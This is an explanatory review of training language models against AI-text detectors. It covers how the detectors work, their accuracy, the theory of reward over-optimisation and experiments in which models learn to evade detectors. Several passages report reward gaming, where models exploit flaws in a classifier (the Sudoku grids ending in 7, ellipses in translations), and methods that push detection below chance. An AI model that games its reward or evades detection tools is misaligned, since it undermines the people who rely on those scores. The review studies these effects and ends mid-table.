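# AI-text detectors as a training target for language models: does writing that evades them get worse?

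## What detectors measure and how their scores can steer a model's writing

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that a language model, rather than a person, wrote a passage. Teachers use detectors to check essays, publishers to check manuscripts, and websites to check posts. Developers can also use a detector's score to steer a model's writing. They can train the model until its writing scores as human, keep whichever of its drafts scores as most human, or rank rival models by how often their output passes. Whether this makes the writing better, worse or merely different depends first on what the score measures.

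A higher detector score can indicate either AI or human writing, depending on the scale. Pangram's open version, for instance, scores text from 0 for fully human to 1 for AI. A human score uses the opposite direction and is the probability a detector gives that a person wrote the passage.

### How detectors tell human and machine text apart

Many commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Pangram is the one researchers now test most closely against its rivals. Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded the company behind it in 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026) describes the training. The company starts with licensed human documents written in 2021 or earlier, before machine text spread online. For each document, it has a language model write another with the same topic, length and tone. The network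 then learns to tell the human document from the machine-written one. The matching matters because a network trained on human diaries and machine-written recipes could reach high accuracy by learning to recognise recipes. The company also collects the documents the network still gets wrong and trains it further on those, a step the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) calls hard negative mining.

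The network is a language model that Pangram has retrained to classify text, with no hand-built list of telltale phrases. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity at successive layers to find where human and machine text become distinguishable. After layer 2 the classifier was already 83% accurate, which they compare to the decent results that plain word counts give. By layer 24 it made no errors on a small test set. A similar classifier identified the family of models behind a machine text 91% of the time, although nobody had given the network labels for that, so the network has picked up something close to authorial style.

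Every label in this procedure records who wrote a document, not whether it is clear, accurate or worth reading, so a detector learns to identify authorship rather than quality. The two can still be related. If the machine doubles are blander than their human originals, blandness helps to separate them and will count against a text. If the doubles are better organised, good organisation will count against a text too. The network may also rely on accidents of its training collection. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) treats it as unresolved whether modern detectors learn general traits of machine language or quirks of particular datasets.

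Statistical detectors work without labelled pairs. They use a language model as a measuring instrument, since such a model assigns a probability to each next word given the words before it. For a text of N words, the average log-probability is

L = (1/N) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | all earlier words)

and perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model, is exp(−L). The assumption, as *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) puts it in its survey of these methods, is that machine text follows a model's own probabilities more closely than human text does. The simplest detector of this kind flags whatever has low perplexity. Fast-DetectGPT, a refinement, compares the probabilities of the words on the page with those of alternatives that the model might have produced in their place. Binoculars uses two models. *SPADE* (2026) describes its score as a ratio: the perplexity of the text under one model, over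 a "cross-perplexity" that captures how surprising the two models find each other's predictions on the same passage. The divisor corrects for passages where almost any continuation would be surprising.

Text can have low perplexity without being machine-written. The Declaration of Independence appears thousands of times in language models' training data, which makes each word of it easy to predict, and Aerts reports that perplexity detectors tend to label it AI-generated. (Pangram competes with such detectors, but the mechanism is easy to follow.) Training a model to evade a perplexity detector would push it towards less predictable words, while training it to evade a classifier would push it towards whatever features marked the human texts in the classifier's training pairs. Outsiders cannot always tell which kind of detector they are dealing with. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes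 the commercial detector GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on how much the predictability of the words varies through a text; *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural classifier trained end to end.

*SPADE* runs Binoculars with pairs of models, including Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. Falcon-7B is a base model, trained only to continue text. The Instruct version has also been through post-training, the later training on instructions and preferences that turns a base model into an assistant. Aerts traces much of the recognisable AI manner to this stage, in which a model acquires a lasting preference for helpful, clear answers. Detectors often give text from base models high human scores, even when the models have had no training to evade detection.

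Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training that trains a model towards answers people prefer. On the two tasks they studied, RLHF raised the quality of the texts but also tended to make them longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. A low human score from a detector therefore cannot by itself mean that the writing is poor.

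### How accurate current detectors are

A detector flags a text as machine-written when its AI score s is at or above a threshold τ. The false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags (s ≥ τ), and the false negative rate is the share of machine texts it misses (s < τ). Raising τ means fewer human texts are flagged but more machine texts are missed. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

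The most detailed outside audit is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) by Jabarian and Imas, two University of Chicago researchers who declare no conflict of interest. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and had four models of the time write a counterpart to each. Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.997 in any genre, and GPTZero's ranged from 0.96 to 1. An older open classifier, built on the output of GPT-2, ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 and was no better than chance in many genres. The researchers then ran the machine texts through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites machine text to pass as human. GPTZero then missed around half or more of the texts in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

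Pangram reports even stronger figures for its current generation. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.3396% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures must come from more than one set of texts, because a detector with those two error rates on one set would have an AUROC of at least 0.996. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, which quotes the company's model card, the false positive rate was measured on a million English web samples, the false negative rate on about 520,000 texts by 26 models, and the AUROC on Pangram's own corpus.

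Later tests by others support the false positive rate better than the miss rate. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1 on 24 public datasets. Pangram's co-founder Emi is one of the paper's twelve authors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on web pages from a control period, where any flag was probably an error, and on machine text in languages other than English. Epoch AI tested an earlier version on passages by 99 well-known authors and on machine texts. Some of the machine texts were written from a prompt of a few words, and others by a model asked to imitate five passages by an author.

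| Test of Pangram | Version | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 2025 | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3% to 2.7%, by model |
| Glickenhaus and colleagues (company) | 4 | 0.0041% | 0.34% |
| Epoch AI, plain prompt | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | 3.3.2 | (same 495) | 30 of 297 |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
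| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29%, non-English only |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* points out that anyone can measure false positives on writing from before language models existed, but a miss rate depends on which machine texts the testers thought to generate. This is why the right-hand column varies so much. In Epoch AI's imitation test, the misses were concentrated in scientific prose, where Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twelve of Pangram's 30 misses were "mixed" verdicts, which Epoch AI counted as failures. A University of Florida team (2026) was much more negative about the whole field, concluding that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Human writers also dispute individual verdicts.

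When a detector is used as a training target, its miss rate matters most, because a model rewarded for passing will drift towards whatever the detector misses. A near-zero error rate on ordinary output is weak evidence that the detector will catch text optimised to pass it. Pangram deliberately tunes its detector to allow more misses than false positives. In an earlier version, a false positive was five times less likely than a miss, which is a sensible choice for a tool that can get a student accused of cheating.

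### Reward, feedback and benchmark

The deepest intervention is to use the human score as a detector reward, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model writes several texts for a prompt, the detector scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that texts like the high scorers become more probable. Over many rounds the model's habits shift. Trainers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting behaviour, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

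average human score − β × KL(model in training, starting model)

where KL measures how far the two models' word probabilities have drifted apart and β sets the price of drifting. Nothing in the human score refers to a reader's interests. If β is small, the model can settle on any text that passes, and a score that tracks quality in ordinary writing may stop tracking it once a model optimises for it.

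Raschka's *Building an AI Text Detector From Scratch* (2026) sets up a teaching example of this loop, in which a small language model is trained to evade a small classifier that returns an AI score from 0 to 100. Raschka cautions that the score is the classifier's estimate relative to its own training data, not a general probability that a machine wrote the text. This matters more in a training loop, which can push the writing well outside that data. Good detectors also have a practical drawback as training targets. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's average scores for machine and human passages differed by 0.80 to 1, where 1 is the largest possible difference. With scores bunched at the two ends, most early drafts would get almost the same reward, which would give the model little information about which drafts were slightly more human.

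Cost is another constraint, since training can require scoring a great many drafts. Desai and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words costs $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate when simply prompted to judge authorship, so a developer who wants a detector reward no longer needs a specialised detector.

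Filtering and feedback use a detector's score without changing the model's weights. A program can generate ten drafts and keep the one the detector scores as most human, or a person or model can revise a draft after seeing its score. Raschka suggests a modest use of feedback, which is to ask a chatbot to correct one's grammar while keeping the text at 0% AI. Filtering can only select from what the model would have written anyway. Revision can change the text more, because each round builds on the last, but any harm or benefit is limited to that document.

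Used as a benchmark, the score compares models by how readily detectors identify their output, without changing any text. Epoch AI set out to test detectors, but its results can also be used to rank the models that wrote the imitations. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitations and 5% each of Claude Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's, which would make Gemini the most human-sounding of the three. Originality.ai, another commercial classifier, missed 27% of GPT-5.5's and 14% of Gemini's, which puts GPT-5.5 first. With 99 passages per model the percentages are rough, but the ranking clearly depends on which detector is used. A benchmark can also indirectly become a target if developers start competing on it.

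### What studies mean by quality

Detectability has a definition, but studies of text steered by detectors use "quality" for several different measurements. A text can improve on one of these measurements while getting worse on another.

To measure expert preference, researchers ask professional writers, editors or specialists to compare texts, ideally without knowing where each came from. These experts notice stale imagery, loose structure and an inconsistent voice. But panels are small, their members may share the tastes of one profession, and an expert who recognises machine prose may mark it down for its origin. Ordinary readers are closer to the audience for most writing, and researchers can recruit far more of them. But they usually judge short pieces quickly, so they can miss factual errors and mannerisms that only become tiresome over many pages.

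Task accuracy measures whether an answer is still correct after the prose around it has changed, or whether a model can still solve the problems it solved before training. It is the hardest of these measures to dispute, but it doesn't measure style, so a clumsy paragraph with the right answer gets full marks.

Many studies use another language model to rate the quality of the writing, which is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. The judge's preferences come from the same kind of post-training as the prose it grades, so it may reward the style that readers have tired of. Even when researchers withhold the author's name, a quality rating may partly reflect a judgement about whether a machine wrote the text, because the strongest models that Desai and colleagues tested recognise machine prose about as well as Pangram does.

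Automatic proxies for writing quality are cheaper still, but they can mislead, as the descriptive statistics in the Jabarian and Imas audit show. By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from the length of sentences and words, the human novels averaged grade 45 and the machine versions between 8 and 11. The human average was inflated because some of the old texts had no full stops, so the formula treated an entire excerpt as one sentence. The audit also measured lexical diversity as the ratio of distinct words to total words. The machine texts scored higher than the human ones in every genre and for every model, so a study that equated varied vocabulary with good writing would have rated them better in every comparison.

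Researchers often use perplexity as a rough measure of fluency, with lower values counting as better, but statistical detectors treat low values as a sign of machine authorship. A model that learns to pass such a detector will tend to produce text with higher perplexity, so a study that measures quality by perplexity will report a decline whether or not readers would notice one. Rewriting studies usually avoid this problem by measuring similarity of meaning, which involves converting the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers and comparing them. The comparison can show that the topic and most of the content have survived, but a dropped "not" or awkward grammar may hardly change the score. It also can't be used for text that a model writes from scratch, because there is no original to compare.

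## Why raising a detector score could improve writing or damage it

A detector learns from labels of authorship, not quality, but training a model to raise the detector's human score could still improve the model's writing if high-scoring texts also happen to be good. The mathematics of detectors and reward training shows when to expect improvement or damage.

### What an ideal detector measures

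Imagine a detector that sees equal numbers of human and machine texts and has exact knowledge of how probable every text is from each source. Write p_human(x) for the probability that a person produces the text x, and p_model(x) for the probability that the model does. Classifiers usually learn by a rule that pays log d when a human text gets the score d, and log(1 − d) when a machine text does. For the text x, the average payment is proportional to

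p_human(x) × log d + p_model(x) × log(1 − d)

The slope of this expression with respect to d is p_human(x)/d − p_model(x)/(1 − d). Setting it to zero gives the best possible score:

D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_model(x))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues derived this formula in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), which introduced training a generator against a detector. A text four times as likely to come from a person as from the model scores 0.8, and one equally likely to come from either scores 0.5.

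Quality doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the score only through the two probabilities. To see how, sort all texts by their quality, q. The odds that a person wrote x then split into two factors:

p_human(x)/p_model(x) = (share of human texts with quality q / share of machine texts with quality q) × (the same ratio for x among texts of quality q only)

If 10% of human texts and 10% of machine texts are excellent, the first factor is 1 for an excellent text, so its excellence doesn't affect its human score. If 20% of human texts and 10% of machine texts are excellent, excellence doubles the odds that a person wrote the text. If machine texts are excellent more often than human ones, excellence lowers the human score. The second factor covers every other difference between the two sources, such as vocabulary, rhythm and frequently used phrases.

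Nobody knows these probabilities for real writing. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains that a detector trained on a finite set of examples only approximates the ideal one. The detector therefore makes errors, which a model can learn to exploit during training.

### How far training moves a model

The KL penalty stops a model from jumping straight to the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution that maximises the penalised score:

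new probability of x = (1/Z) × old probability of x × exp(r(x)/β)

Here r(x) is the human score, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the model in training and this solution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the quantity is largest only when the model matches this solution.

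Because human scores lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one text over another by at most exp(1/β). That is about 7 at β = 0.5, 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

An invented example shows what this does to quality. Suppose that a model writes three kinds of text:

- polished assistant prose, with a starting share of 0.90, a human score of 0.02 and a quality of 6 out of 10;
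- vivid, specific prose, with a share of 0.08, a score of 0.70 and a quality of 8;
- short, flat prose, with a share of 0.02, a score of 0.95 and a quality of 3.

Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following results.

| β | Polished | Vivid | Flat | Average human score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.09 | 6.10 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 23% | 10% | 0.27 | 6.18 |
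| 0.2 | 17% | 44% | 39% | 0.68 | 5.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 25% | 75% | 0.89 | 4.24 |

Moderate pressure raises average quality a little. Vivid prose starts out four times as common as flat prose, so it takes most of the share that polished prose loses. But flat prose has a human score 0.25 higher than vivid prose, and this difference has more effect as β gets smaller. It multiplies the odds of flat over vivid prose by 1.6 at β = 0.5 and by 12 at β = 0.1. Average quality peaks near β = 0.5 and is back at 6.10 by β = 0.3. The human score keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who watched only that score would not see that quality had started to drop.

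Filtering drafts without any training produces the same pattern. Keeping the highest-scoring of ten drafts raises average quality to 6.39. Keeping the highest-scoring of a hundred lowers it to 3.66, because a hundred drafts nearly always include a flat one, which scores highest.

As 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between human score and quality across the texts the model is currently writing. This covariance is positive when better texts tend to score higher. In the example, it starts at +0.05 and falls to −0.30 by β = 0.2. A correlation between score and quality in a model's ordinary output therefore predicts only the first steps of training.

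Strong pressure would improve the writing in this example if the short prose were excellent. If its quality were 9, the average would rise from 6.22 before training to 6.75, 8.05 and 8.74 at the same three values of β. Under strong pressure, the average depends mainly on the quality of the texts with the highest scores, however rare they were to begin with.

### Over-optimised rewards

The rise and fall in the example illustrate Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the law and applies it to reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer, and to discriminators, networks that tell real examples from generated ones, as AI-text detectors do.

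Their experiment measured the effect for reward models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human judgement, the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

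best of n drafts: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the damage that builds up later. When the researchers chose the best of n drafts, the gold score peaked at d = a/(2b). They worked out that curve from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so optimization could go further before the gold score began to fall.

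Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways for a proxy to fail. If the proxy equals true quality plus random noise, some of the optimisation selects for lucky noise, but under ordinary assumptions true quality still rises, only more slowly than the proxy score suggests. They attribute the decline in true quality mainly to optimised texts moving outside the range of examples the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. A detector could fail in the same way if plain, short sentences distinguished the human texts in its training pairs and a model learned to write nothing else.

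In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. A developer would still need a separate measure of quality to know when to stop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for true quality.

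More data makes a proxy safer to optimise against, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The largest gain in gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. At that rate, squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

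These experiments probably overstate how well detectors would work as training targets, because their proxies were trained on labels of what they were meant to measure, while detectors are trained on labels of authorship. Raising a detector score may not improve the writing even at first, and more training data will make the detector better at identifying authorship but not a better measure of quality.

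High accuracy on ordinary examples offers little protection either. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues showed this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) with Sudoku grids, which a program can check perfectly. They trained a classifier on a million examples to tell valid grids from invalid ones. Of these examples, 500 (0.05%) were invalid grids ending in 7 that they had deliberately labelled valid. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test examples, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. A model trained to raise the classifier's score soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. Its average reward passed 0.8 out of 1, yet fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. When the same kind of model was trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid, 74.7% of its grids were valid.

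Pang and colleagues saw a similar effect in translation from Chinese to English. Their learned reward almost always scored an ellipsis close to 1, and by the end of training more than three quarters of the translations contained one. An ellipsis is harmless in most sentences, which is probably why the reward didn't learn to penalise it from the labelled data.

### Scoring as more human than people do

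A model can also raise its score by exaggerating a human habit, without exploiting any error in the detector. Suppose 40% of human paragraphs and 10% of a model's paragraphs contain a sentence fragment, and the detector measures nothing else. By the ideal formula, a paragraph with a fragment scores 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and one without scores 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. Human paragraphs then average 0.56 and the model's average 0.44. If the model put a fragment in every paragraph, it would average 0.8, well above the human average, but it would use fragments far more often than people do.

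*Humanizing the Machine* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes in its theory that human text scores higher on average than the original model's text, but lower than the maximum a text can reach. The paper argues that a detector tends to overfit the most obvious differences between human and machine text, so its score doesn't fully capture how human a text is. The fragment example suggests that the assumption holds even for a detector without this fault, as long as some human texts score higher than others.

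From this assumption they prove that some value of β makes the trained model's average score equal the human average, and that any smaller β overshoots it. In the fragment example, the averages match at β ≈ 0.22, where the model uses fragments in 40% of its paragraphs, as people do. At β = 0.1 it uses them in 86%. Experiments in the same paper suggest that overshooting also happens in practice. After their intervention, the AUROC of the detector Binoculars on text from Mixtral-8×7B fell from 0.94 to 0.31, so the detector usually ranked machine text as more human than human text.

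Real texts differ in far more than one feature, so a model can match the human average score while writing quite differently from people. In theory, a different reward would fix this. If the reward is the log odds, log(D/(1 − D)), and β is 1, then exp(r/β) equals p_human/p_model. Multiplying the old probability, p_model, by that ratio gives exactly p_human. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a case of this kind, in which the reward corrects the starting model's probabilities and training recovers the target distribution exactly. But this requires an ideal detector and the right β. At β = 0.5, the same reward gives probabilities proportional to p_human²/p_model, which again exaggerates whatever people do more often than the model.

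### Why a fixed detector does not protect variety

A detector scores one text at a time. A thousand copies of one passing essay get the same reward as a thousand different passing essays, so a fixed detector gives the model no reason to vary its writing. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising a reward with no KL penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward perfectly captured how much people like each text, although readers who love one story don't want only that story. Training experiments have also measured losses of variety.

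Pangram's scores bunch near 0 and 1, so as a reward they would be close to pass or fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses rewards of this type. Every model whose texts all pass gets the maximum reward, even if it only ever writes one text. Adding a KL penalty for departing from the starting model makes the optimum unique. As the penalty's weight, β, shrinks towards zero, the theoretical optimum approaches the starting model with the failing texts removed and the rest in their old proportions. Sampling from the starting model until a text passes would give the same result.

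A neural network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, so it has to give up some variety or accept a lower pass rate. When β is very small, training favours the pass rate. Dymetman gives a toy case with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One candidate model passes 93% of the time and stays close to the ideal proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Once β is small enough, the second model scores better on the training objective.

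The learning process can add to the imbalance. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the update to each outcome is proportional to how often the model already produces it. If two styles earn equal rewards and some of the model's texts still fail, both styles gain at the expense of the failures, but the more common style gains faster. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a model trained with a standard method mostly visited one of them.

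Researchers disagree about how much a KL penalty helps. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it prevents collapse, because the exact optimum gives every possible output a probability above zero. Sinha and colleagues argue that the penalty only works against the tendency to collapse and needs careful tuning. The three-text example supports their more cautious view. At β = 0.1, the probability of polished prose is still above zero, but it has dropped from 90% to 0.3%.

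### Retraining the detector as the model changes

Retraining the detector on the model's latest output can reverse the incentive. If the model has learned to put a fragment in every paragraph, the retrained detector would give paragraphs with fragments a score of 0.4/(0.4 + 1) = 0.29 and paragraphs without them a score of 1, so the reward would favour leaving fragments out. This incentive would disappear only when the model used fragments in 40% of its paragraphs, as people do.

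Goodfellow and colleagues prove the general result that if the detector is always optimal for the current model, the generator does best only by reproducing the human distribution exactly. The detector then scores every text 0.5. Their proof that training reaches this point assumes unlimited capacity, a detector that reaches its optimum at every step, and small direct changes to the generator's probabilities. Real networks don't meet these conditions.

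A retrained detector also helps keep the model's writing varied, because any text the model repeats too often soon becomes easy to detect. But it pushes the model towards ordinary human writing, with typos, padding and weak arguments in their usual proportions. If the human texts had an average quality of 5, matching them completely would lower the example model's quality from 6.10 to 5. A collection of outstanding essays would raise it instead, so the quality of the model's writing would depend on who chose the human texts.

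Retraining a reward model is different because the new labels record which texts people prefer. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total movement d over k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the final gold score if a and b stay the same from round to round. There is no reason to expect the same benefit from retraining a detector, since its new labels only record who wrote each text.

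Companies that make commercial detectors update them from time to time, but not after every few steps of someone else's training run, so a model in training effectively faces a fixed detector. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training a generator for too long without updating the discriminator it is trained against can lead to "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator's output becomes too uniform.

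Researchers trained text generators against detectors well before today's chatbots. In *SeqGAN* (2016), Yu, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a small generator according to a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a text was real. Since the discriminator could judge only complete texts, they scored an unfinished one by having the generator complete it several times and averaging the scores. They regularly retrained the discriminator on equal numbers of real and generated examples. They reported better results than ordinary training achieved in generating poems, political speeches and music, and many variants followed.

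Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, found that much of this apparent progress came with a loss of variety. Most of the studies had measured only the quality of individual sentences. The paper compared the GANs with a model trained in the ordinary way to predict the next word, whose temperature was lowered so that it chose its most likely words more often. One standard test used an artificial language, so that researchers could calculate exactly how plausible each generated sequence was. Lower scores were better. SeqGAN had scored 8.74 and the best of its listed successors 6.91. The ordinary model scored 9.40 at normal temperature and 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. It got the best score on the test, 4.58, at a temperature near zero, where it produced the same sequence over and over.

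News text showed a similar pattern. LeakGAN, a successor to SeqGAN, scored higher than real news sentences (0.44 against 0.38) on a measure of how closely word sequences matched those in real news. But its sentences also overlapped more with each other, at 0.67 against 0.38 for the real ones. When Caccia and colleagues compared models at equal levels of variety, ordinary training produced higher-quality text than adversarial training at every level. In their own adversarial model, variety dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial phase began, even though the discriminator was learning alongside the generator. The versions that did best had a low learning rate and a long period of ordinary training beforehand, so adversarial training had changed them relatively little.

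A later system, ScratchGAN, skipped that period of ordinary training and still closed much of the gap. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports that it achieved slightly better consistency across whole texts than ordinary training, but worse consistency from word to word. All these generators were tiny by current standards, and many of their sentences barely made sense. A modern model already writes fluent prose, so learning to imitate people can improve its writing less, and training on a misleading detector score can damage it more.

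## Experiments that train a model on a detector's score

Since the text GANs, researchers have started with a language model that already writes fluently. They rewarded it when a fixed detector rated its text as more likely to be human-written, then compared its writing before and after training.

### Early experiments on tweets and web text

In *How well can machine-generated texts be identified* (2023), Schneider, Steuber and colleagues trained open models with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters to imitate tweets, then rewarded them for tweets that a classifier labeled as human-written. The classifier's F1 score was about 0.93 or higher for each model before the reward training and between 0.004 and 0.146 afterwards. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine tweets caught, and a perfect score is 1.

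The detector supplied only part of the reward. Schneider and colleagues also wrote eleven rules, any of which could make the reward negative even if a tweet evaded the detector. A tweet lost reward if special characters made up more than a quarter of it, if it repeated a word more than twice, if it had more than three emojis, or if fewer than a quarter of its words were in a dictionary. A second classifier, trained on human judgements of grammar, penalised ungrammatical sentences. Two further rules penalised the model when more than 10% of the tweets in a batch began with the same word or with a number.

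The researchers arrived at these rules by reading the logs of trial runs. They report that training could work without the rules, but with much worse results, such as "Something for Administrator930 Macy's Displays! RIP Family Members".

The rules in effect list faults that the detector didn't reliably penalise, including bad grammar. The classifier was trained to tell real tweets from the output of fairly fluent models, so its training data probably contained too little gibberish for it to learn to score gibberish as machine-written. Variety had to come from the batch rules because a fixed detector doesn't reward it.

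These additions also made it harder to evade the detector. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers lowered the grammar threshold from 40% to 30%. This model evaded the classifier best, reducing the classifier's F1 score to 0.004, but its language was worse. Setting the threshold too high could make training fail altogether, because the model couldn't produce tweets that both met the grammar rule and evaded the detector.

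Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, used a KL penalty instead of handwritten rules. Llama-2-7B, a base model, wrote two continuations of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) for the opening of a web page. Training then made the model more likely to write the one that the detector scored as more human. Training against RoBERTa-large, an open classifier from OpenAI, lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63 while perplexity rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. A weaker KL penalty brought the AUROC down to about 0.3, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

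The perplexity figures measure how well the model predicts a collection of human web pages. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 8.7 to 9.0, so the trained model could still predict human prose almost as well as before, but this is only indirect evidence about the quality of its own writing. For more direct evidence, Nicks and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose the more fluent and coherent continuation from those written by the trained and untrained models.

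| KL penalty (β) | AUROC of RoBERTa-large | Perplexity on human text | GPT-4 preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.84 | 8.7 | (50%) |
| 5 | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

Writing quality, as measured by GPT-4, improved slightly when the model was lightly optimised for the detector's score and declined when it was heavily optimised, as the theory of over-optimised rewards predicts. The decline was larger than the improvement.

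With GPTZero as the detector and the weakest penalty, the model's perplexity on human text rose to 29.8 and its writing fell apart. Given the opening of a neuroscience abstract, it continued with "'lost' British Army battalions at Singapore fell foul of Zener Cards". Models trained with stronger penalties wrote plausible neuroscience from the same opening. (The paper gives two AUROCs, 0.16 and 0.57, for what seems to be the mildest of these GPTZero runs, so it is unclear how well the models evaded that detector.)

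The content can also contain less obvious errors. One sample from a model trained against RoBERTa-large gives a university's rate of drug counselling as 0.47% and says the national average is about 1,245.9 times higher, which would be well over 500%. Samples from Llama-2 without this training also contain invented claims, and Nicks and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets.

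Their tests with other detectors give some idea of what the models had learned. Training against a simple detector that flags predictable text cut that detector's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.32, but RoBERTa-large's rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. Training against the commercial detector Winston AI cut its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.20, while the median across five detectors rose from 0.75 to 0.78. In both cases the model had apparently learned to exploit a weakness in one detector. Training against RoBERTa-large carried over better, reducing Originality.ai's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69. The text may have become more like human writing, but Originality.ai uses a similar kind of network and could share RoBERTa's weaknesses.

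### Changes in length, vocabulary and repetition

In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) recorded in much more detail how a detector reward changed a model's writing. They were preparing for a contest in which unseen detectors would judge the texts, so they trained against a substitute, a classifier with an F1 score of 99% on its validation texts. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small assistant model, with a reward of 1 minus the classifier's AI score.

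For each of 66 test prompts, the model wrote up to ten drafts, stopping when one had an AI score below 0.2. If none did, the researchers kept the draft with the lowest score. They compared training all of the model's weights with training an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Model | Evasion rate | Words | Type-token ratio | Words used only once | Repeated word pairs | Repeated word triples | Reading ease |
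|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.5% | 551 | 0.478 | 0.339 | 0.138 | 0.043 | 41.9 |
| All weights, β = 0.05 | 98.5% | 374 | 0.414 | 0.258 | 0.223 | 0.106 | 52.7 |
| All weights, β = 0.10 | 80.3% | 434 | 0.329 | 0.189 | 0.361 | 0.214 | 52.1 |
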